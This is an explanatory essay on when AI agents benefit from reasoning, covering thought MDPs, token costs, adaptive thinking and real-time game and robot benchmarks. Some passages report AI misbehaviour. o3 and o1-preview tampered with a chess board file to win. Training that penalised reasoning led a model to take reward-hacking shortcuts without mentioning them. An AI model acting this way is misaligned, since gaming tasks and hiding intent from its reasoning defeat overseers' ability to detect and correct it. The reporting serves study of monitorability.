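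The two kinds of thought should respond differently to training. A switch can be a single token, however long the task is, and training can make it unnecessary by giving the agent the better behaviour from the start. A calculation needs more tokens as the problem grows, and training can't remove it if the network can't solve the problem in one pass. Theorem 5 applies to both, because it requires only that the new thought state have a higher value. Proposition 4 applies to switches but fails for calculations the network can't do in one pass.

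### Learning to visit two corners

Hanna and Corrado tested the first kind of thought in a 5 × 5 grid. The agent could move in four directions or output the letter A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. In pre-training, the agent imitated a player that used A to mean "go to the lower right corner" and B to mean "go to the upper left corner". At each step the player had a one in four chance of choosing a letter again, so the imitator wandered between the corners, switching targets at random.

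The agent then had to learn a new task by trial and error, which was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left. It received a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. Hanna and Corrado compared four agents, with five training runs each:

| | Can output letters | Can't output letters |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Learned fastest | Began to learn, but took many more rounds |
| Not pre-trained | Didn't learn | Didn't learn |

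Letters were useless to an agent that hadn't learned to act on them, as Theorem 5 would suggest. Hanna and Corrado were surprised that the pre-trained agent without letters learned at all. Moves could also act as a switch. After two or three moves down in a row, the agent tended to carry on to the lower right corner, because the network took its whole history as input and had learned that such moves usually continued. The right sequence of moves was harder to discover than a single letter.

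At first, the agent that learned fastest spent about 30% of its steps outputting letters. This share fell during training and settled at about 15%, close to the ideal of about 14% (two letters in a 14-step episode). When Hanna and Corrado watched a trained agent, it output A, walked to the lower right corner, output B and walked to the upper left.

This case differs from the corridor more than it first appears to. The fall from 30% to 15% came mostly from the agent losing the random changes of mind it had picked up in pre-training. It kept the two useful thoughts, although the best policy has none. Limited computation is unlikely to be the reason, since the task is simple enough for the network to work out where to go from its history. More likely, the agent had found a method that worked and rarely practised doing without it. If it left out a letter, it would often wander off and earn nothing.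 Policy iteration avoids this problem by comparing every action in every state.

### Reasoning comes back when training switches it off

Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows a switch of this kind in a language model. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, in which the software inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go. Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of model in non-thinking mode with GRPO, a method that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. The original model scored 74% in thinking mode.

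The model was mainly returning to its thinking mode, with the reasoning now in the visible answer, rather than learning new mathematics. The reward depended only on the final boxed result, so most of this text still counts as thought under Hanna and Corrado's definition.

The best evidence comes from exchanging activations between the original and trained models. Zhu and colleagues identified eight dimensions in each layer that distinguish the original model's two modes. While the trained model wrote its answers, they kept resetting those dimensions to the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 41% to 24%, which removed 75% of the gain from training, and answers shrank from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. Resetting eight dimensions chosen for their large overall variation removed only 22% of the gain. Giving the original model the trained model's values in the dimensions that distinguish the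 modes produced half the gain.

They also amplified the effect of training by multiplying the change it made to the weights. Accuracy peaked at 72%, below the original thinking mode's 74%. When they tripled the change, 51% of answers contained the tag that closes a block of reasoning, even though the software had already closed the block.

Zhu and colleagues trace the effect to the comparison of responses within each group. Correct responses to a question resembled the thinking mode slightly more than wrong ones did, so reinforcing them moved the model toward thinking. A single training step on real data produced this shift, but the shift disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores within each group.

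All this fits the first half of the corridor example, where the agent learns to move to a more valuable thought state that it already has. But after the switch, the model calculates at length, so both views of a thought apply. The experiment is little evidence about the second half, in which thinking disappears, because the reward didn't favour shorter answers. Even with a discount, thinking could remain worthwhile. The original models' thinking responses averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens. A model choosing between 74% accuracy with 17,000 tokens and 17% with 2,700 should choose the longer responses for any $\gamma$ above about 0.9999.

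### Training models to skip reasoning

Other researchers have added a reward for brevity and let the model choose whether to reason. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with and without reasoning. The model begins each response with a token that selects the mode. They then used reinforcement learning with a small bonus for correct responses that skipped reasoning.

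| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if it always reasons | 90.6% | 65.6% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy if it never reasons | 75.1% | 25.5% | 20.2% |
| Share skipped before reinforcement learning | 45.2% | 42.5% | 40.4% |
| Share skipped afterwards | 77.6% | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 92.4% | 69.2% | 64.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model skipped reasoning at about the same rate on all three benchmarks. Afterwards, it skipped reasoning on most of the easier MATH-500 problems but on few of the AIME competition problems. On average, it used 43.9% fewer tokens than a model that always reasoned.

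The model that always skipped reasoning still wrote an average of 1,890 tokens per answer on MATH-500 and more than 10,000 on AIME 2024. Some of the working had evidently moved into the answer, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, used three modes and discounted the reward for length in two of them. For a correct answer after $L$ tokens, the reward was $1.3\times0.99984^L$ in the shortest mode, $1.2\times0.99994^L$ in the middle mode and 1 in the longest. The shortest mode therefore gave the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, and the longest did so beyond about 3,000. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 76% shorter on primary-school problems, 41% shorter on MATH-500 and 12% shorter on AIME. Accuracy on MATH-500 changed little, from 79.6% to 78.2%.

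A similar change can occur in an agent that searches for information between thoughts. *AdaptR1* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of steps without thinking from 13% to 51% on Musique, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, while the answers improved. Most other tests use mathematics, as *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) points out, so it is less clear how well models judge difficulty on other tasks.

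These results fit the repaired proposition fairly well. Under a length penalty, thinking fades on problems that the model can solve briefly and remains on those it can't. The results are weaker evidence for the fading seen in the corridor, where the agent stops thinking because its immediate actions improve. Kassenaar and colleagues' model learned which problems it could already solve with less reasoning, but it didn't become more accurate overall. Labiosa and Hanna's navigation agent is a closer match because its reflex improved.

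A model can also stop thinking before it has learned to do without it. In *AdaThinking-E* (2026), a model that had learned to answer both with and without reasoning soon stopped reasoning on every question, however hard, when its developers applied ordinary GRPO. This resembles Proposition 4, but a model that had learned to do without reasoning would have stopped on easy questions first. Xu and colleagues attribute such collapses to the way GRPO compares and weights responses of very different lengths. If short answers score higher, a long correct answer can score below its group's average, and training then discourages it.

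The choice of mode also reinforces itself, because a model that picks one mode more often gets more practice in it. Kassenaar and colleagues counteracted this by limiting the length of the two shorter modes and adding a correction that favoured underused modes. An earlier version with two modes had failed on a number puzzle. Correct solutions took only about 300 tokens and more reasoning didn't fix the failed ones, so there was no benefit in telling the problems apart, and the model settled on a single mode within 50 training steps.

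### Too many tasks to remember

Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking might be more useful to an agent with bounded capacity. They draw on Javed and Sutton's "Big World Hypothesis", which holds that an agent will never have enough capacity to learn every possible task. Such an agent will meet tasks it has never seen or has forgotten, and thinking might let it quickly apply its existing skills in new ways. Training would keep reinforcing the sub-policies the agent uses often, while the others could fade.

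This limit concerns what the weights can store, not how much the network can compute for each token. A very deep network could still lack room for a direct response to every task, and would then do better to store a few general skills and combine them by thinking. On this account, thinking should disappear from common tasks before it disappears from rare ones, even if they are equally hard. The experiments on skipping compare easy problems with hard ones, so they can't show whether rarity has a separate effect.

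## Does thinking leave the world alone when the task itself stands still?

A mathematics problem doesn't change while a model reasons about it, and neither does the position in an untimed game of chess. For these tasks, the environment state does stay at $s$ during a thought, as the thought MDP requires. Thinking can still have consequences. Tokens cost money and take up room in the context, reasoning can lead the model to search the web or edit a file before it finishes thinking, and during training somebody may grade the reasoning.

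### A tool that does nothing

In March 2025, Anthropic published a tool called "think" for its Claude models that is close to a pure thought action. It accepts text and does nothing with it. According to the tool's description, reproduced in *The "think" tool* (Willison, 2025), it obtains no new information, leaves the database unchanged, and will "just append the thought to the log", which is the thought state.

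Whether a call to this tool is a thought or an action depends on what happens when the harness runs it. The format doesn't settle the question, because the call is parsed like any other tool call, including one that cancels a customer's flight.

Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers, follows a company's policy and changes a database. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 37.0% of the airline tasks without the tool, and 57.0% with the tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about a request. On the retail tasks, where the policy is easier to follow, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. On SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, the tool improved results by 1.6% on average.

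The 20-point airline gain is hard to interpret because some of it may come from the examples' advice on how to reason rather than from the opportunity to reason. The tool without the examples beat the baseline but scored well below 57%, and Anthropic did not report a run with the examples but without the tool.

Claude already had built-in reasoning, called extended thinking, which at the time came before the response began. The think tool let the model stop and reason again after seeing the result of a tool call. This is closer to the thought MDP, where the agent can think in any environment state. Anthropic recommended the tool for long chains of tool calls and detailed policies, and found no improvement for single calls or simple instructions.

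In December 2025, Anthropic began recommending extended thinking over the think tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved. Docker's documentation for a similar tool, *Think Tool*, also calls that tool unnecessary for models with built-in reasoning.

### What a thought uses up

Using a tool that does nothing still costs money. GYIBB's *Gemini 4 Argon Review (2026)*, on a product review site, lists an introductory price for Google's model of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. If reasoning counts as written text, 10,000 tokens of it cost 10 cents. That is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a task worth $1, or by more than 0.1 points on a task worth $100.

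This is easy to add to the model. If each thought costs $c$, its worth becomes

$$q_\pi(s,\tau,c_{\text{thought}})=-c+\gamma\,v_\pi(s,\tau').$$

An improvement step now selects a thought only if $v_\pi(s,\tau')$ is greater than $(v_\pi(s,\tau)+c)/\gamma$. As long as the values aren't negative, Theorem 5 still holds, and the new thought state's value has to exceed the current one's by more than $c$.

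Proposition 4, that the best policy never thinks, gets stronger if each thought carries a penalty $c$. Without a discount, free thoughts only tie with acting at once, but any positive penalty makes acting at once better. A penalty also makes stalling less attractive. In the version of the corridor where every move gives −1, with $\gamma=0.9$, walking from the first cell is worth about −6.1, while thinking forever is worth 0 if thoughts are free and $-10c$ if they are penalised. The agent therefore walks if $c$ is above about 0.61.

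A fixed cost is less accurate when the agent keeps its reasoning, because a harness typically sends the whole context again with every call. If those 10,000 tokens remain through 50 more calls, the model processes another 500,000 input tokens. At full price, this costs $1.00, ten times the cost of generating the original 10,000. GYIBB lists a 95% discount for text that the provider has cached, which would reduce the $1.00 to 5 cents. Even with the discount, acting costs more in a longer thought state, so the reward for an environment action has to depend on $\tau$ as well as $s$.

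Token budgets need a larger change to the model. Cao and colleagues give a sample configuration for a code-reviewing agent with a limit of ten steps and 50,000 tokens. If the limit covers what the agent writes, and it uses 30,000 tokens in the first step, it has about 2,200 for each of the other nine. A thought does no harm if the agent would have had tokens to spare, but may make it fail the task if not. No single value of $c$ can represent both cases.

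The designer can instead add the number of remaining tokens to the state. But every thought reduces that number, and the episode ends when it reaches zero, so thoughts change something future rewards depend on. Strictly, this breaks the rule that the environment stays at $s$, though only mildly, since the number falls by a known amount and nothing else changes. Proposition 4 still holds because an agent with more tokens left can always do at least as well as one with fewer.

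The context window is also a budget, but running out has a different effect. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a model with a 192,000-token window and training episodes that can fill it with thousands of actions. At 1,000 actions, that leaves an average of 192 tokens for each action together with its result and any reasoning. When the window is full, the harness may delete old reasoning, which a thought transition can describe, as with Delethink. But it may also delete from the window the contents of a file that the agent has read, so the agent can no longer see them even though the file still exists.

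When reasoning pushes observations out of the context, the assumption that the policy sees the whole environment state no longer holds, and penalizing each thought doesn't fix this. The agent can reread a file that has dropped out of the context, but that takes an environment action.

A time limit resembles a token budget. If a harness stops the agent after 30 minutes and the model writes 50 tokens per second, the agent can write at most 90,000 tokens, and fewer if it uses any tools. But a busy server or a slow tool can also use up time, so the remaining time falls by an unpredictable amount. A chess clock is the same kind of limit, but it is part of the game's rules.

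MiniMax doesn't rely only on limits. It includes speed in the training reward as

$$r^{\text{speed}}=h\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{completion}}}{T_{\text{baseline}}}\right),$$

where $T_{\text{completion}}$ is the time the agent took, $T_{\text{baseline}}$ is a reference time, and $h$ falls as the ratio rises. If $h$ is a straight line, each second of reasoning has a fixed cost. With any other shape, the cost depends on how much time has already passed, and the state has to record that.

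Adding up the seconds each thought takes can also overstate the total time. Cao and colleagues' runtime can carry out independent reasoning steps in parallel, so three thoughts that take 20, 30 and 40 seconds finish in 40 seconds, but the tokens for all three must still be paid for. Adding a cost for each thought therefore models the money spent better than the time taken.

These costs change what the agent learns only if the training reward includes them. A length penalty does this directly. At 0.0001 per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cancel out a reward of 1. The formal model can represent this exactly as a penalty per thought, but a length penalty affects more than the number of thoughts. The agent also earns more reward by expressing the same content in fewer tokens, and *Monitoring Monitorability* lists this compression as one reason misbehaviour may become harder to detect by reading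 a model's reasoning.

### Looking something up in the middle of a thought

MiniMax trained M2 on examples in which reasoning, tool calls and results alternate. Such an episode can read like one long train of thought, but some of its steps may change the world.

Chess is one of the tasks that the thought MDP is supposed to suit. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. It tampered with the game in 88% of runs and never won normally, while the older o1-preview attempted this in 36% of 123 runs. Thinking about a position doesn't move a piece, but a command issued between two thoughts can. If a formal model of this game listed only chess moves as environment actions, it would have to count the edit as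 thinking.

A task from Yue and colleagues separates the cases more neatly. The agent has to sort a list of numbers that it can't see. It can compare two of them, which reveals their order but leaves the list alone, or swap two of them, which changes the list. Together with the think tool and the calculator that Yue and colleagues use elsewhere, this gives four kinds of step:

| Step | Changes the world? | Brings new information? | Can be a thought action? |
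|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a note | No | No | Yes |
| Using a calculator | No | No, the result follows from the input | Yes |
| Comparing two hidden numbers | No | Yes | No |
| Swapping two numbers | Yes | Not necessarily | No |

The code reviewer in Cao et al.'s example has two GitHub tools that differ in the same way. One fetches the proposed changes, and the other posts a comment that colleagues will read.

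A comparison or a search shouldn't count as a thought just because it leaves the world unchanged. Suppose a document is in one of two folders, with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 for naming the right one. A guess is worth 0.5, while searching before answering is worth 0.9, after one step of discounting at $\gamma=0.9$. Even an agent with unlimited computing power should search. If the search counted as a thought, the best policy would think, contrary to Proposition 4.

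One remedy is to treat each tool call as an environment action and put its result in the environment state. A chain of reasoning with five searches then becomes up to six stretches of thought, and the world does not change during any of them. However, the theory also has to allow for environments that the agent sees only partly. Yue and colleagues therefore divide the state into the text so far, the currently active environment, and a hidden part that the agent learns about only through its actions.

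Another remedy is to make the tool call harmless. Running a program's tests can leave temporary files or add rows to a database. But if the harness runs them on a copy of the project and deletes the copy afterwards, nothing that the reward depends on has changed. If the agent has also read all the relevant code, the test results follow from what it has seen, much as a calculator's output follows from its input, and the run can reasonably count as a thought. This works only if the copy is complete, since a test that connects to a real mail server will still send email.

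### When someone grades the reasoning

The assumption that thoughts earn no reward fails when training scores the model's written reasoning. MiniMax, for example, rewards M2 for well-structured reasoning steps and penalises it for mixing languages.

Both of Hanna and Corrado's main results can fail if thinking earns a bonus. Suppose a thought earns 0.2 and leads from a thought state worth 0.5 to one worth 0.4. With $\gamma=0.9$, the thought is worth $0.2+0.9\times0.4=0.56$, so an improvement step selects it even though it leaves the agent worse placed to act. If the agent can collect the bonus for every thought, thinking forever is worth 2, while a correct answer earns 1. A designer can prevent this by giving the bonus only once or limiting the length of the reasoning.

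Penalties weaken the theorems less, for the same reason that token costs do. But a penalty for particular content also encourages the model to change its wording, whether or not its behaviour changes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training.

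Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that didn't contribute to any production model. During training, wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

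If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop in wording is much larger, so the model may often have said less about a shortcut without hiding it completely.

A simple calculation shows why a penalty might have this effect. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1, an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and the penalty is 0.5. Ignoring the discount, the model's options are worth:

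| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning a shortcut | Penalty for taking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the shortcut and takes it | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When the penalty depends on the reasoning, the model's best option is to take the shortcut without writing about it. The penalty would lead to honest attempts only if the model had to write about the shortcut before taking it. Penalising the shortcut itself makes an honest attempt the best option in either case, but the grader then has to recognise shortcuts from the solution alone, which can be harder than finding an admission in the reasoning.

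Google's report also describes a similar run in which the developers hid the reasoning from the grader, and wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning, rather than something else about the training, caused the drop, though the comparison covers only two runs. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

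Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that such accidents give people a misleading picture of current models. Developers might mistake intentional bad behaviour for an error because the model's reasoning doesn't show the intent. If a company then uses that model's reasoning to start training the next one, the new model could inherit the habit. Redwood Research adds that the mistakes were less serious for the claims in Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic didn't rely much on reading its models' reasoning to support them.

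Hiding the reasoning from the grader makes the direct reward for every thought zero again. But training on the answer can still change how the model reasons, because the same weights produce both. *Monitoring Monitorability* counts this indirect pressure as a risk alongside accidental grading. Some grading of thoughts may be acceptable, and Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes a framework for working out when developers can train on a chain of thought without making it much harder to read.

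## How much does an agent lose when the world does not wait?

An agent can lose most of its ability when the world keeps changing while it reasons. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in autumn 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of abstract games whose rules the agent has to discover. These games are turn-based, so nothing moves until the agent does. The same model solved 9% of 100 small games that kept running while it reasoned.

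These are different games, so the contrast only hints at how much an agent loses by being slow. To measure that loss, an experimenter has to run the same game both with and without waiting for the model, but most benchmarks always wait. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen benchmarks. In nine of them, including WebArena and OSWorld, two common tests of agents that use websites and desktop software, the environment never changes while the model is responding. In OSWorld 2.0, it does in only some of the tasks. Waiting keeps the score from depending on how busy the server is, but it also lets an agent that needs a minute for each action score as well as one that needs a second.

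### A safe turn that comes too late

Pan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of delay. Suppose the agent observes the world at time $t^o$, its response arrives at $t^r$, and the chosen action takes effect at $t^a$. Then

$$\text{response latency}=t^r-t^o,\qquad \text{action age}=t^a-t^o.$$

The action age is longer than the latency if a finished response has to wait for the game's next step. In a thought MDP, the action age is in effect always zero, because the action applies to the same environment state the agent saw, however long it thought.

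One example comes from Snake, where the player steers a snake towards food and the snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds, with or without a new command. When the agent saw the board at step 201, turning left was safe. Its response took 824 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved another square down, and the left turn ran into a fatal decoy at step 203. If the agent saw the board exactly at step 201, the action age was 1,333 milliseconds, or two full steps, compared with a latency of 824 milliseconds.

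On the same assumption, cutting the latency to 700 milliseconds would have changed nothing, but cutting it to 660 would have saved the snake. A small gain in speed can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on when the world next changes.

How much the agent loses also depends on the default action, which the environment applies until the agent chooses. In Pan and colleagues' games, the last command stays in effect, so the snake continues in a straight line and Mario may keep running towards an enemy. Standing still by default is often safer, unless something is about to hit the agent.

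### A better player that loses to a faster one

Pan and colleagues' benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game. Models read a text description of the game instead of images and choose among the legal actions. The researchers compared GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response in live games, with Jev, which took about half a second. Jev is a "decision model", which scores a list of given choices instead of writing out an answer.

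Both models played ten test tasks of each type, once with the game frozen during every response and once with it running. The scores measure progress towards a target, such as eating 85 pieces of food in Snake, so 100 means reaching it.

| | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario (running and jumping) | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
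| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flapping through gaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

When the game pauses to wait for each response, GPT-6.1-sol plays better than Jev in five of the six games, all except River. In live games, GPT-6.1-sol averages 1.51, about 3% of its paused score, while Jev averages 13.51, about 48% of its paused score. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol's median response took 14 seconds, during which the snake makes 21 moves. It ate about 36 pieces of food per game when the game waited, and about one piece every ten games when it didn't.

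Jev's loss in Snake is harder to explain, because 95% of its responses took no more than 0.44 seconds, well within a step. Rare delays may account for it. If only 1% of responses come late, a game of 200 moves has an 87% chance of containing at least one late response, and a single wrong turn can end the game. Jev also has little time to spare. When Pan and colleagues doubled the speed, a step took about as long as Jev's median response, and its Snake score fell from 15.0 to 1.7. Bird is the only game in which live play did not lower Jev's score. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because the agent chooses a whole schedule of wing flaps, which continues while it works out the next one.

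A model can respond quickly and still score poorly at these games. Open-Jev-2B, another decision model, responded in 0.41 seconds and averaged only 1.65. StartLux 27B had the best live average, 16.62, and responded in 0.82 seconds, which was slower than Jev. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a model that writes text, responded in 1.6 seconds and scored 5.95.

### The same model at five speeds

In *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) varied the speed more widely and had agents play from screenshots, using a mouse and keyboard. In one of their 100 minigames, the agent enters a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys drift and rotate, so a key may have moved by the time the click lands. AI agents wrote the games and other AI agents checked them. Each game came with a solver program that could read the game's internal state. The solver shows that a solution exists, but not that a player can find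 it from the screen.

A countdown was not enough to make a game count as real-time. Aggarwal and Welleck required three things:

- No plan that ignores what is happening on the screen works every time.
- What the agent has recently seen is enough to choose an action that will still be right after a delay.
- A good action can lose value during the delay because the scene itself changes.

The third condition rules out tasks such as those with a token budget or a time limit, where the agent may run out of time but nothing else changes.

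GPT-6 Astra played every game at the highest difficulty and with its highest reasoning effort. Agents often take more than ten seconds to choose an action, so the middle column shows how much game time passes during a ten-second response.

| Speed of the game | Game time during a 10-second response | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 s | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 s | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.6 s | 48% |
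| 64 times slower | 0.16 s | 57% |
| Paused | none | 75% |

The model and the games stay the same, so the rise from 9% to 57% is good evidence that slow responses cause most of the failures. The largest increase comes when the time per response drops from seconds of game time to a fraction of a second.

The last increase, from 57% to 75%, is harder to interpret because the paused setting also changes what the model sees. Each observation in that setting contains three to six frames from a window of up to 0.8 seconds, so the model can see which way things are moving. In the live and slowed settings, it gets a single screenshot. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks stay difficult even when the environment changes slowly, but the extra frames could account for part of the difference.

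Each game also has a second version that does not require real-time action but has the same goal, controls and difficulty. Astra solved 66% of these, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57%, compared with 5% of the originals. For weaker models, speed is a minor problem. Qwen3.8-27B solved 2% of the versions without time pressure and 1% of the originals.

In these versions, extra reasoning helped much more when the task waited or ran slowly. Raising Astra's effort from low to the highest setting lifted it from 58% to 66% where the task waits, but only from 8% to 9% in the live games, a difference of one game. When the games ran 64 times slower, it reached 57% at the highest effort and 42% at low effort. More reasoning produces a better action but delays it, and at normal speed the two effects roughly cancel out. The thought MDP's discount for delay shrinks the reward for a correct action,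 but it can't represent a delay that makes the action wrong, as happened to the snake.

One of the two researchers played 20 of the live games and solved 9, taking 2.2 minutes per game on average, compared with Astra's 7.2. That 45% solve rate is only a rough estimate, since it comes from one person and 20 games (the 95% interval is about 26% to 66%), and the player had helped to build the benchmark. Still, many of these games are evidently hard for people too.

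### What remains when the clock stops

Astra failed a quarter of the games even when they were paused. GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, solved 6.0% of the games live and 29.8% paused, averaged over all five difficulty levels. Even if Luna were infinitely fast, it would therefore still fail about 70% of the games.

Aggarwal and Welleck looked for the other causes, mostly using Luna. One is difficulty following changes over time. Pausing raised Luna's success from 20.4% to 31.4% on versions that have no time pressure but require the player to interpret motion, order or duration. On versions with neither time pressure nor this requirement, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Aggarwal and Welleck conclude that models struggle to reason about changing scenes even when they have time. But pausing also gives Luna the extra frames, so without pausing it may simply have lacked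 the images it needed.

Unfamiliar controls are another cause. In games where the player must discover how the controls work, giving Luna a written rulebook raised its success rate in live play from 11.3% to 16.2%. Games that combine more demands are also harder. In paused play, Luna solved 55.6% of the games that required one of the four capabilities the researchers labelled, such as planning or understanding three-dimensional scenes, and 23.2% of those that required all four.

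RealtimeBench leaves out some of these difficulties because its models receive the state of the game as text. Its results are therefore more informative about decisions and delay than about agents that have to work from a camera.

### Thinking before the fast part

An agent can avoid part of the loss by doing its slow reasoning in advance and leaving the quick decisions to a faster program. Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run programs that could request screenshots and send the same mouse and keyboard commands. Its success rate rose from 9% to 31% in live games, but only from 66% to 74% in the versions without time pressure, so most of the benefit came from speed.

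For the drifting keyboard, Astra wrote a program that found each key by matching it against stored images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. In another game, where the player has to stop rotating gears at the right angle, Astra's program estimated each gear's speed and released the clutch when it predicted the marker would reach its target. This deals with action age directly, because the program chooses an action for the state in which it will take effect.

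When the models could write code, extra reasoning also helped in live games. Astra solved 31% at the highest effort and 14% at low effort, while without code the two settings were practically equal. With code, the longer reasoning produces a program that acts quickly many times, instead of one late click. Luna benefited much less, going from 1% to 5%. Programs can also fail when the model has the right general idea. In a game about tilting a board, Astra's program tracked the ball and steered it along a planned route but still failed.

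Pan and colleagues used a slow model to write lessons for a fast one. Their method, Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement (TORSI), has GPT-6.1-sol as the teacher and Jev as the student. Each round works as follows:

1. Jev plays live games, and the software records what it saw, what it did, and how late its actions were.
2. GPT-6.1-sol studies the failures. It goes back to saved positions and tries other actions with the game paused or slowed.
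3. It drafts written advice, Jev tries the draft at live speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises it.
4. Jev plays separate validation games with the final version, and keeps the new advice only if its average score goes up.

One resulting lesson for Snake is to check the turn after next as well as the immediate one, and not to chase food into a dead end. GPT-6.1-sol gives no help during the scored games, and Jev's weights don't change.

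After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, and it improved in all six types of game. Practice by both the teacher and the student seems to matter. After one round, Jev averaged 19.35 with the full method, but only 13.08 when GPT-6.1-sol wrote advice from the recorded failures alone. It averaged 14.14 when only the teacher practised and 13.07 when only the student did, though the researchers did not equalise the amount of practice. Jev's final score is still below the 28.3 it reached without lessons when the games waited.

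The same advice raised the average scores of three other models, but unevenly. StartLux 4B's average rose from 12.22 to 25.05, and about four fifths of that gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2.0 to 64.5. StartLux 27B's average rose less, from 16.62 to 20.43, and its scores on Tetris and Temple fell.

In the thought MDP, a lesson is part of a thought state that lasts through every action of the game. The slow reasoning that produces it happens between scored games, when a pause does no harm, so the assumption of a static environment holds again for that reasoning. But TORSI needs saved states or an environment it can reset, so a teacher can replay a lost game of Snake from the move before the mistake but cannot do the same with a real traffic accident.

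### Cars and robots

Hanna and Corrado give no measurements for autonomous driving, their own problem case. Like the snake, a car keeps moving by default. At 100 km/h, it covers about 14 metres in Jev's average response time and more than 500 metres in GPT-6.1-sol's. These distances are only a rough guide, because the response times come from games and real driving software would not send every steering decision to a large language model.

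Delay matters less for a robot arm at a table, because the objects in front of it usually stay where they are. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, describes tests at the data company Toloka with a physical two-armed robot. In the harder test, the robot had to pick the correct one of three objects and put it in the correct one of two containers. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts when it controlled the movements itself based on what it saw, but only 30% when it wrote a control program in advance. This reverses the result from the live minigames, where writing code helped a lot. Toropov attributes the program's failures mostly to cases nobody had anticipated, such as oddly shaped clamps. A model that looks at the scene as it works can adapt to these.

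Toropov reports that direct control still "required adjustments for latency". For instance, an arm moving at a set speed will overshoot if the command to stop comes late. But speed alone was not enough for success. When the models chose from a list of ready-made movements based on a text description, Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test with one object and one container, and Jev succeeded in none.

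In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The controller makes the rapid adjustments for the model, much as Astra's programs did in the minigames. Slowness may explain the failures, but a model may also lack the motor skill to control joints, however much time it has.

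Robot results have improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in November 2026 language models ranked first and second in the company's index of robot control, ahead of all systems designed for robots. In three months, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% across five benchmarks, but Playground still describes robots as slow.

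Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model in the minigames, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

These scores don't measure how much delay lowers performance, which would require running the same tasks with the simulator waiting and with it running. They also don't contradict Astra's 9% in the live minigames. An abacus or a box on a table doesn't change while a model thinks, so a slow model could do well even if the simulator never paused. The worst results point to a lack of skill in handling dishes and laundry, which don't change while a model thinks either. Together, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher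 rack in 90 attempts, and none got a complete load of laundry into the washing machine.

### Offices and markets

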